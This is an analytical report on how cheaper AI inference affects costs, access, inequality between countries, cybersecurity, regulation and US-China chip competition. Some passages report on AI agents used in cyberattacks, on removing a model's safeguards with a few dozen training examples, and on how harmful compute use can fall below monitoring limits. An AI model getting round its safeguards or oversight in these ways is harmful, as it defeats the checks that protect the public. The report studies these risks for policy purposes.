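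A cheap model can cost more overall when its work is expensive to check. The news site VentureBeat planted five bugs in one of its own programs and gave four models three attempts at each. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports the results. The last two columns here add $25 per attempt for a programmer to spend 15 minutes checking it.

| Model | Successes out of 15 | Inference per success | Inference and checking per success | The same, inference 10 times cheaper |
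|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $8.90 | $46 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $3.22 | $45 | $42 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $2.00 | $77 | $75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $0.25 | $94 | $94 |

DeepSeek is by far the cheapest model on inference alone, but the most expensive once checking is included. A tenfold price cut would then push the buyer towards Fable 5.2. The test is too small to separate Fable 5.2 from Opus 5.5, which passed 10 attempts in a second round with a higher limit on its steps. None of the four models fixed the hardest bug, but all of them fixed the simplest one every time, so DeepSeek was the sensible choice for that bug.

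### Running models on the user's own machine

A model that runs on a laptop or an office server has no charge per token, and nobody can raise its price or close the user's account. A doctor can use it on patient notes without sending them to another company, and it works in a village with no signal.

Small models that run locally have become good enough for much of what people ask. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 of them on a million real questions. The share of questions they could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025, and their accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Data-centre chips running the same model still achieved at least 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of local chips. The questions were single requests, so the results have little bearing on agents with long contexts.

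Running a model at home seldom saves money. Epoch AI gives the example of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs just under $2,500. The same money would buy 1.6 billion output tokens from Qwen3.5-27B in the cloud. At 50 tokens a second, the card would have to run for eight hours a day for three years to produce that many. The comparison omits cloud charges for input tokens, which would favour the card. It also omits the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer, which would favour the cloud. The cloud is cheaper for most individuals because providers process many users' requests together. A hospital that runs one server for hundreds of staff gets some of the same benefit.

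If a breakthrough lowers cloud prices, people have less reason to buy their own hardware. But if it also shrinks the memory a model needs, they can run the model on machines they already own.

Local users also have to use models that are less capable than the best available. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, with an estimated lag of 6 to 12 months for the RTX 5090. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because benchmarks can overstate the abilities of small models.

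The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, and Mantell and Stewart report six to seven months for cybersecurity. But those figures cover models of any size, and the largest are far too big for a gaming card. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that in roughly 18 months a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, one of the large open models. If that is right and GLM 5.2 is about four months behind the frontier, models that run on gaming cards are nearly two years behind it. A forecast in a talk is weak evidence, but it suggests that 6 to 12 months is optimistic.

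The models that a given laptop can run have still improved quickly. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open model that could run on the top MacBook Pro scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 two years later. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, so nearly all of the gain came from better and more compressed models. The index doesn't support the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, because a score of 20 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The scores are also for the most expensive MacBook, which very few people own.

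The lag matters more for some jobs than for others. Someone who wants a letter translated may not notice that the model is a year old. But a year-old model may be of little use for the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time a year before Fable 5.2.

### Adoption by country and income

Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, that 16.3% of the world's people used generative AI in the second half of 2025. In the richer countries of the "Global North", 24.7% of the working-age population used it, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months, while prices were falling fast.

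Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found a similar pattern in the use of Claude. A country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use per person. If that relationship holds across the whole range of incomes, a country ten times as rich has about five times the use per person.

People in richer countries can more easily pay for tokens, but they also have more office jobs, better internet connections and more schooling. In most countries anyone online can already use a basic chatbot for free, yet the gap in use between richer and poorer countries has persisted. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was only 24th in Microsoft's ranking, with 28.3%. The United Arab Emirates led with 64%, followed by Singapore with 60.9%. Microsoft says the leading countries had invested early in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use.

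Some people can't use a cloud model at any price. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and the IEA puts the number without electricity at around 730 million. A model stored on a phone would work without a connection, but only for people who have a phone powerful enough to run it and somewhere to charge it.

Language is a separate obstacle. Microsoft researchers found that in countries where most people speak languages with little online text, the share of AI users was about 20% lower than income and internet access would predict. South Korea's experience suggests that better models can help. The country rose from 25th to 18th in Microsoft's ranking within six months, which Microsoft attributes to the models' improved Korean, government policy and popular new features.

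The best sign that price matters is the spread of DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free and whose models anyone can download. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Partnerships with companies such as Huawei also helped to promote it there, so price was not the only factor.

Cheaper inference would probably most help institutions in poorer countries that want to pay for AI for many people at once. At the tutoring costs given earlier, a school system with a million pupils would spend $390 million a year on lessons with Fable 5.2, or $11 million with Qwen. A tenfold price cut would reduce these bills to $39 million and $1.1 million. Pupils seem likely to use such a service, since Anthropic reported in January 2026 that people in lower-income countries were more likely than those in richer ones to use Claude for coursework. The school system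 would still have to pay for devices and internet connections, and teachers would still need training.

### Wider access and new dependence

The case that cheap inference democratises AI rests on facts that few people dispute. More people can afford a given level of ability each year, and open-weight models let them run it without asking anyone's permission. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, calls these models one of the main ways for countries in the Global South to gain AI capacity of their own. Because someone else has already paid for the training, a ministry without advanced chips can download a small model and adapt it to local needs. (It can also remove the model's safeguards, as can anyone else.)

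But Gomes also argues that cheap inference changes a country's dependence without ending it. If the cheapest option is a foreign company's cloud service, the country no longer needs its own chips, but its data passes through that company. A 2024 study that Gomes cites found public cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, in only 39 countries, and regions with AI chips in 30. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such chips, and all other countries had 52. A country that buys cheap inference also doesn't learn how to train a model for its own language or laws.

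Users of someone else's AI platform can lose access to it. The Decoder reports that evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had scored only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A business that had built its work around Fable 5 could have faced the same interruption.

Local models avoid that risk, but they rely on software that someone has to maintain. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied llama.cpp, a free program for running open-weight models on ordinary computers. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio use it. They classified 7,681 changes its maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. The program started as a way to run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary processors, and now supports 104 families of models and 17 kinds of hardware or hardware interface.

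Companies have taken over much of the work on llama.cpp. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026. Nvidia made roughly half of the 2026 changes to the Vulkan code, which is meant to work on any maker's graphics chips, and at least one of its additions works only on Nvidia hardware. In February 2026 the founder and core team became employees of Hugging Face, the main website for distributing open models. Hugging Face had already contributed the code that downloads models from its site and a script that converts them to llama.cpp's format.

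The companies that develop the models do little of this work. The median company made no changes to the code that runs its own models, and together the companies made 6.7% of the changes related to models. A new model may therefore be free to download but impossible to run at home until someone at Hugging Face or a volunteer adds support for it. Lee and colleagues conclude that local inference lets more people take part while control moves to hardware makers, Hugging Face and the core maintainers. Their recommendations include public funding for local inference software.

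Their data show who does the work, which is not quite the same as who has power over users. They do not report a case in which Hugging Face or Nvidia used its position to shut out a model or a competitor. Nvidia's additions made the program faster for people with Nvidia cards. Because the program is open, AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads have also been able to make their own chips work with code written for Nvidia's.

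Dependence on llama.cpp is also much easier to escape than dependence on a cloud service. A cloud customer could lose access to their current model overnight, while a model already on a laptop would keep working if Hugging Face closed. The llama.cpp licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so another group could take over the maintenance. Until then, users would mainly miss out on new models.

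## Who gains when every actor's AI gets cheaper

A ministry that can run ten times as many copies of a model is better off, but whether it gains on its rivals depends on whether they can do the same and on what they all want the copies for. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines the same problem for data, looking at who would benefit if machine learning needed less of it. It concludes that the obvious answer, small firms with little data, is only partly right. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) extends the argument to developers' spending on training.

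### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a developer spends *i* dollars on training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, *f_h(i)*, and the quality of the algorithms determines how good a model those operations produce:

*performance = f_a(f_h(i))*

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's error rate on test data. Performance improves with spending, usually with diminishing returns. When chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, the whole curve of performance against spending shifts, which has two effects.

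As AI gets cheaper, more actors can afford a given level of performance, which is called the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys a better model, which is called the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large laboratory, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and a capability that appears once a model is good enough. As efficiency improves, the laboratory gets the capability first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the laboratory's newest model is much better, so the leader stays ahead even as capabilities spread. The leader is also usually the first to discover a dangerous capability, which gives society time to prepare before it spreads.

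Both effects also apply to inference. Cheaper inference lets everyone run more operations per dollar, and so produce more useful output. An actor can increase its output in two ways. It can run more tasks, and twice the chips will do twice as many. Or it can let the model think longer about each task, which often raises the score by only a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

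The claim about the order in which actors get a capability applies less well here, because it assumes that they use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper. Anyone who can pay for tokens gets a new capability on the day a company starts selling it, and anyone with suitable hardware gets it when a developer publishes the weights. In both cases, the developer's decision to release the model matters more than the user's budget.

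Cheaper inference also doesn't directly help a small actor train a better model, except somewhat in reinforcement learning, where the model uses inference to generate many attempts at each task.

A lead in chips can also outlast a lead in training. A rival who downloads or steals a model's weights eliminates the developer's lead in training that model, but still has fewer chips and so can run fewer copies of it.

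### An example with two countries

Suppose country B has 20 million people and enough chips for AI agents to complete 5 million tasks a day. Country A has ten times the compute, so it can complete 50 million. At 150 Wh per task, Bahi's reference value for a coding agent, B's chips and their cooling would draw about 31 megawatts and A's about 310. B's government wants to offer every resident one task a day, such as help with a tax return. Someone then finds a way to complete five times as many tasks with the same chips.

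| Who has the 5-fold gain | A's tasks per day | B's tasks per day | Ratio | Share of B's people served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 million | 5 million | 10 to 1 | 25% |
| Both | 250 million | 25 million | 10 to 1 | 100% |
| B only | 50 million | 25 million | 2 to 1 | 100% |
| A only | 250 million | 5 million | 50 to 1 | 25% |

If both countries get the gain, the ratio between them stays at 10 to 1 and the absolute gap grows from 45 million to 225 million tasks a day. But B can serve its whole population, which would otherwise have required four times as many chips. This would be a large improvement for B's residents, though not for its generals if they care about the ratio.

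The ratio stays the same because the gain multiplies what each country already has. Tucker and colleagues also consider improvements that in effect give everyone the same extra amount. In inference, something similar would happen if a technique shrank a good model enough to run on the phones and laptops people already own. Suppose A and B have equal populations, and the devices in each country could do 20 million tasks a day. A's total would rise from 50 to 70 million and B's from 5 to 25 million, so the ratio would fall to 2.8 to 1 even though both countries have the technique. This would apply only to models small enough for such devices, and those models are well behind the frontier.

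The same AI output can also be worth more to some actors than to others. Tucker and colleagues point out that a feature that makes people use a service 5% more earns far more for a company with many users than for one with few. Similarly, a country with good digital records and many software firms can get more value from each task its AI performs.

The leader may also respond by buying more chips. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others. If demand for AI is elastic enough, greater efficiency raises the revenue from each chip, which makes buying more chips attractive. If A doubled its stock and B could not afford to, the ratio would rise to 20 to 1, even though both had become more efficient.

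### Ceilings on useful performance

A leader's advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would make little difference.

The gains from longer thinking can reach a ceiling in the same way. Suppose both countries use the same model on a set of hard problems, and A can afford ten times as many tokens per problem. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds 12 points, about the average McFadyen and colleagues found on FrontierMath, and no score can exceed 90.

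| Shared gain in efficiency | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| 5-fold | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| 100-fold | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| 1,000-fold | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The gap stays at 12 points until A reaches the ceiling, and then B catches up. This has already happened on some tasks. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, longer thinking added almost nothing in medical conversations, so two hospitals with the same model would do about equally well however much the richer one spent. A bigger budget still helped on hacking puzzles.

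A ceiling on a test score can be misleading, however. Tucker and colleagues calculate how many times in a row a system can be expected to succeed before its first error, if it succeeds with probability *p* each time:

*expected successes before an error = p / (1 − p)*

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 99 steps on average before its first error, and one that does so 99.9% of the time would complete 999. The two would score less than a point apart on a test, but in a long job where any error ruins the result, the second could work ten times as long before failing. A small remaining gap in scores can therefore matter a great deal for agents.

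Even when the performance gap has really closed, the leader may keep its customers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, making it inconvenient to switch to an equally good competitor.

When a product is useful only above a minimum level of performance, a shared improvement can increase the leader's advantage. Tucker and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example. If a shared improvement makes only the best company's cars safe enough to sell, that company has the market to itself until the others improve further.

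### Contests that only one side can win

In a zero-sum contest, an actor benefits only by doing better than its opponent. Pilz and colleagues list financial trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can decide who makes the profit, as well as lawsuits and the competition for people's attention. Economists often model such contests with a formula like this one, where *A* and *B* are the resources of the two sides:

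*B's chance of winning = Bʳ / (Aʳ + Bʳ)*

The exponent *r* measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. With *r* = 1, if A has 10 times B's resources, B wins about 9% of the time. A 5-fold gain for both sides leaves this at 9%. If only B has the gain, its chance rises to 33%, and if only A has it, B's chance falls to 2%. With *r* = 2, B's chance is 1%, rising to 20% if only B has the gain.

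So the shared gain that let B serve its whole population gives it no advantage in this kind of contest. B may not even save money, because a side that kept the savings while its opponent spent them on more computation would fall behind. Two trading firms could each run five times as many models without either gaining on the other.

Few real rivalries are purely zero-sum. With cheaper AI, both sides in a lawsuit could search five times as many documents, and although only one can win, the judge might reach a better decision.

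### Secret methods and published ones

Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to benefit most from new methods, because they employ many of the best researchers and increasingly publish less of what they find. OpenAI described the architecture and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies also design their own chips and can use them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. In the example, these advantages make a gain for A alone more likely than a gain for B alone.

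DeepSeek is an important exception. It has published how its models shrink their caches, and any competitor can copy the method.

A secret gain of this size would probably give A a temporary lead. If B's algorithms improved 3-fold per year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, B would need about 18 months to make up a factor of 5. Over that period A's lead would shrink from 50:1 to 10:1, assuming A's own methods did not improve. A could use the time for work with lasting results, such as finding flaws in other countries' software or generating data to train its next model.

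A's companies might also sell cheap tokens to people in B, who would then get much of the benefit even though B lacked the method. But A's government could cut off their access.

### Attackers and defenders

Attackers and defenders in computer security are already using cheaper AI. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers use programs that direct AI agents to search for weaknesses. These programs were designed for testing an organisation's own defences. Attackers run them on cheap, capable open models, or on closed models accessed through illegal resellers. Artex, the program attracting most attention, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

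This is mainly an access effect. According to the NCSC, the agents exploit no new weaknesses and give typical attackers no new capabilities. They look for things like leaked passwords and badly configured systems, but they work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. The security firm Infrawatch has found such programs on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those machines may belong to legitimate testers.

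Lower costs bring smaller victims within reach. An attack is worth attempting for money when

*chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt*

If an attempted attack costs $100 and succeeds 1% of the time, the attacker needs each success to bring in more than $10,000 to make a profit on average. If the cost falls to $10, each success only needs to bring in more than $1,000, so a small shop or a dental practice may become worth attacking.

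The NCSC's finding doesn't show how much of the rise is due to cheaper inference, because ready-made attack programs also became widely available. People who buy resold access may already pay much less than the list price, and if so, a further price cut would change little for them.

Some attackers already have more victims than they can handle. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, which draws on a Reuters report, describes a US company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands. They asked it to "wait patiently" until they had capacity. Cheaper tokens would do little for that gang until it also automated its negotiations. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the general pattern that the human part of a job limits how much gets done once inference is cheap.

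### What the strongest models can do

The newest closed models show the performance effect. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The testers had deliberately left no way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* adds that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

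Few criminals can build models like these. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports the NCSC's view that only highly capable states can develop their own AI models for attack, while everyone else uses what is available. What most attackers can do with AI therefore depends on how soon open-weight models catch up.

Lawfare describes a safety evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released one to two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive with them on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Mantell and Stewart estimate, an open-weight model that can break into a network like Zero Energy would appear in the first half of 2027. Defenders would have until then to prepare, and somewhat longer if the first such model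 is too large for most attackers to run.

### The case that defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected software companies before any general release. According to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*, Mozilla used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found 22 in version 148. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The comparison is not exact because the Firefox versions differed, and it shows the value of a better model more than that of a cheaper one.

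The British government is trying something similar. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to search government code, uncovered hundreds of potential issues in its pilot. The Record reports that under a five-year plan called Cyber Shield, pairs of AI agents would work on critical infrastructure, one looking for weaknesses and the other defending the system.

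Cheaper inference would let both attackers and defenders run more searches for software flaws. Whether this helps the defender depends largely on how many flaws it can fix. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each complete search by a model has a 20% chance of finding any given one. The company that makes the program searches first and fixes what it can, and then an attacker searches. At today's price each side can afford one search, and at a tenth of the price each can afford ten.

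| | Flaws the company finds | Flaws it fixes | Flaws left | Flaws the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's price | 20 | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| A tenth of the price, company can fix everything it finds | 89 | 89 | 11 | 10 |
| A tenth of the price, company can fix only 20 | 89 | 20 | 80 | 71 |

The same price cut reduces the number of flaws the attacker finds from 16 to 10 in one case and raises it to 71 in the other. Real flaws vary in how easy they are to find, and an attacker may need only one. But the calculation shows why a browser maker that can write fixes quickly and send them to all its users may gain from cheap inference, while a hospital with old equipment may lose.

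Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, worried in October 2025 that AI would reveal more vulnerabilities than organisations could handle. In The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, he predicted a "painful correction" for those unable to use AI to defend themselves, but expected the UK to end up in a far better position.

Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers, who lose little if their AI agent crashes someone else's server. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon says the obstacle is usually organisational politics more than technology. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow and says automated defence may struggle to keep up. For now, the NCSC recommends automating the lowest-risk actions, which often means having the AI advise a human.

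In the near term, cheaper inference probably helps attackers against badly protected organisations. Those organisations can still protect themselves, because standard good practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. The agents are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least until someone designs stealthier ones. The long-term advantage for defenders is a forecast, and it depends on organisations fixing vulnerabilities much faster. The NCSC now advises them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

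Other fields may favour the attacker more. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable biology model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a weaker model. Cheap inference also does little to shorten the time it takes to test and manufacture a treatment.

### AI on board drones

Energy per inference limits a weapon directly when the weapon has to carry its own computer and battery. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that drones depend on. A drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a data centre, only one that can run on board.

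Suppose a small drone has a 50 Wh battery and uses 150 watts to stay in the air and 15 watts for its computer (invented figures). It can fly for about 18 minutes. If inference took a tenth of the energy, the drone could fly for less than two minutes longer. More importantly, the same 15 watts could run a model that needs ten times as much computation, or a lighter and cheaper chip could run the existing one.

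Such gains would reach armed forces that have no large data centres, so a country's share of the world's AI chips is a poor guide to who benefits. Drones that intercept other drones would improve too. The aircraft and their operators would cost the same as before.

### Laws that count training compute

Governments can't easily measure how dangerous a model is, so some rules use compute as a substitute. The European Union's AI Act, as Gomes explains, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. European Commission guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose.

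Cheaper inference weakens the link between these numbers and what a model can do. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as many as inference. A model with 27 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the higher threshold. If that model becomes ten times cheaper to run, its users can run it ten times as long on each problem for the same money and solve harder problems, but its training compute stays the same. Distillation also weakens the link, because it produces capable small models with far less training.

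The threshold also doesn't count the computation used to serve users. With a model of 50 billion active parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP of inference would produce 100 trillion tokens, roughly as many as the OpenRouter marketplace processed in 2025. An actor could generate that many tokens with a model below the threshold.

Changes to a finished model can also escape the rules for providers. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who changes a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little compute to count as significant.

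Regulators can still use the training threshold to identify the developers most likely to produce a new dangerous ability first. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing these developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". Regulators can then test the newest models during the months before other developers catch up.

### Monitoring large users

A government can also watch who is running AI on a large scale. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud providers should check their customers' identities, look for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down models that are causing harm. A few providers own much of the world's AI compute, so a government would need to deal with only a few companies.

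A fixed reporting limit would catch fewer harmful operations as inference got cheaper. Suppose providers had to report every customer using at least 1,000 chips, and some harmful operation needed 1,000. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, it would need only 100. The government could lower the limit to 100, but it would then have many more customers to check. If the number of customers above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, there would be ten times as many.

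Some harmful uses are already too small for such a rule to cover. In McFadyen and colleagues' simulated attack on a network, the longest attempts used 100 million tokens. A chip producing 2,200 tokens a second, as in the earlier example with 100 users and short contexts, could generate that many tokens in about 13 hours. Real agents would take longer because they use longer contexts, but a single server would still be enough. Gomes adds that no cloud provider can see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

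The reply to this is that large-scale deployment still needs many chips. An operation that takes 20,000 chips today would take 2,000 after a tenfold efficiency gain, and somebody would still have to build, power and pay for a data centre to house them. Its owner may instead keep all 20,000 and run ten times as many agents. If everyone shares the gain, today's largest users will still be the largest. A rule covering the hundred largest users, whatever their size, would keep applying to much the same companies and governments, though those just below the cutoff could do more each year.

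Each argument is right about a different kind of harm. Chip monitoring remains useful against harms that require very many AI systems at once, such as an attempt to influence a whole country's voters through individual conversations, but it does little against harms that one capable agent can cause. For those, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling other things the attacker needs, for example by having companies that make DNA screen their orders.

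### Limits on open weights

Publishing a model's weights does not let everyone use it if it is expensive to run. Few individuals can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. Cheaper inference removes that barrier for models that developers have already published, and nobody can recall those weights. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of the most advanced models share weights only with responsible researchers.

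Gomes opposes restrictions on access unless governments also offer a supervised alternative. He expects users to turn to informal channels or to foreign providers outside Western regulation, which would leave governments knowing less about what people do with AI. His evidence includes the smuggling of restricted chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence is indirect, since neither example shows what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights.

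The NCSC's finding partly supports each side. Attackers are using cheap open models, as critics of open weights feared, but they are also buying access to closed ones from illegal resellers. Keeping weights secret would therefore not be enough without better checks on who is using an account. Still, a company can close a resold account when it discovers one, but it cannot withdraw a model that someone has downloaded.

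Gomes would prefer to build safeguards into the hardware. Chips could prove what software they are running, and those that did not could be limited in how much computation they do. This would take years to have much effect, because the chips already in use lack such features. Cheaper inference would also weaken any fixed limit, because someone could do more harm with an unverified chip within the same limit.

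## How cheaper inference changes the balance between the United States and China

American companies can get far more AI chips than Chinese companies can, and since 2022 the US government has used export controls to keep it that way. In the simplest case, inference would become ten times as efficient in both countries, and the ratio between how much AI each can run would stay the same, as in the example of countries A and B. But the two countries run different chips, and a technique that suits one chip may do little for another.

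### The gap in chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Epoch converts both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, 26 times as much.

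That is a reasonable guide to training, which depends heavily on arithmetic. For inference it exaggerates the gap, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading weights and caches from memory. Huawei's 950DT can do about a seventh as much 4-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's B300 but has half the memory bandwidth (4 terabytes a second compared with 8).

Huawei's other chips read memory more slowly. Half of this year's output is the 950PR, which Huawei intends for prefill and which has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. Together, the chips in Epoch's estimate have a bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes a second, roughly 5% of Nvidia's total. The first row of the table uses that sum, and the other two use Epoch's estimates of what Huawei could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that most AI chips need.

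| Huawei's output | Nvidia's lead in arithmetic | Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all chips | 26-fold | about 19-fold |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | nearly 200-fold | 71-fold |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 100-fold | 32-fold |

These figures compare two companies' production in one year, not two countries' stocks of chips. Nvidia sells to much of the world. Chinese firms have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and also buy from Chinese makers other than Huawei, which had only a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a quarter of China's AI compute comes from chips rented remotely and another fifth from smuggled ones. The gap in compute available to the two countries' companies is therefore probably well below 26-fold. But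 Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips usually achieve less of their theoretical speed.

### What limits Huawei's supply

Memory is the tightest limit for now. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch expects Huawei to make this year, only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About 430,000 use Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the US restricted sales in December 2024, or memory smuggled since. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has started producing HBM3, which South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

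Epoch expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly. In 2026, Nvidia had access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei could get from Chinese factories, and by 2028 that should fall to 11 times as much. But by then Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that SMIC also gets far fewer working chips from each wafer.

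Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, but Epoch thinks they will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The gap in memory bandwidth would be smaller under Huawei's plans. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should read 14.4 terabytes a second from memory, about two thirds as much as the Rubin chips Nvidia is introducing in 2026. Epoch calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, even if China's memory industry expands 18-fold by the end of that year. Nvidia should make nearly 100 million in 2028.

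More efficient inference could ease the memory shortage. In the earlier example of 100 users with 128,000 tokens of context each, a chip with 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth generates 92 tokens a second if the caches are like those of Llama 3 70B. With caches as small as those of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a chip with the 950PR's slow memory could generate about 2,600. A laboratory that redesigned its models to have such small caches could use chips without HBM. Epoch mentions this possibility but points out that the same advances would also help Nvidia's customers.

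### How export controls reached inference

The early controls limited how fast a chip could do arithmetic and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within those limits. It does arithmetic only about a seventh as fast as an H100, but Somala, in *Ban the H20*, reports that it has more memory (96 GB compared with 80) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.4). With few users, the H20 generates up to 20% more tokens a second than the H100, which is close to the 18% difference in bandwidth, as expected when reading from memory is the bottleneck. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

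Somala argued that the US should stop these sales quickly, because chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training. A chip that a Chinese company bought before a ban could keep serving users for years. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, but it reversed that decision in the summer.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further. It ended the presumption that the bureau, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, would refuse licenses to sell the H200 to China. The bureau now considers each application individually. The H200 is much better than the H20 at both training and inference, yet China has in effect blocked imports to make companies buy Chinese chips. Hindustan Times reports that many H200s are said to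 be sitting in Hong Kong. China's government evidently thinks that building its own chip industry is worth some loss of compute now.

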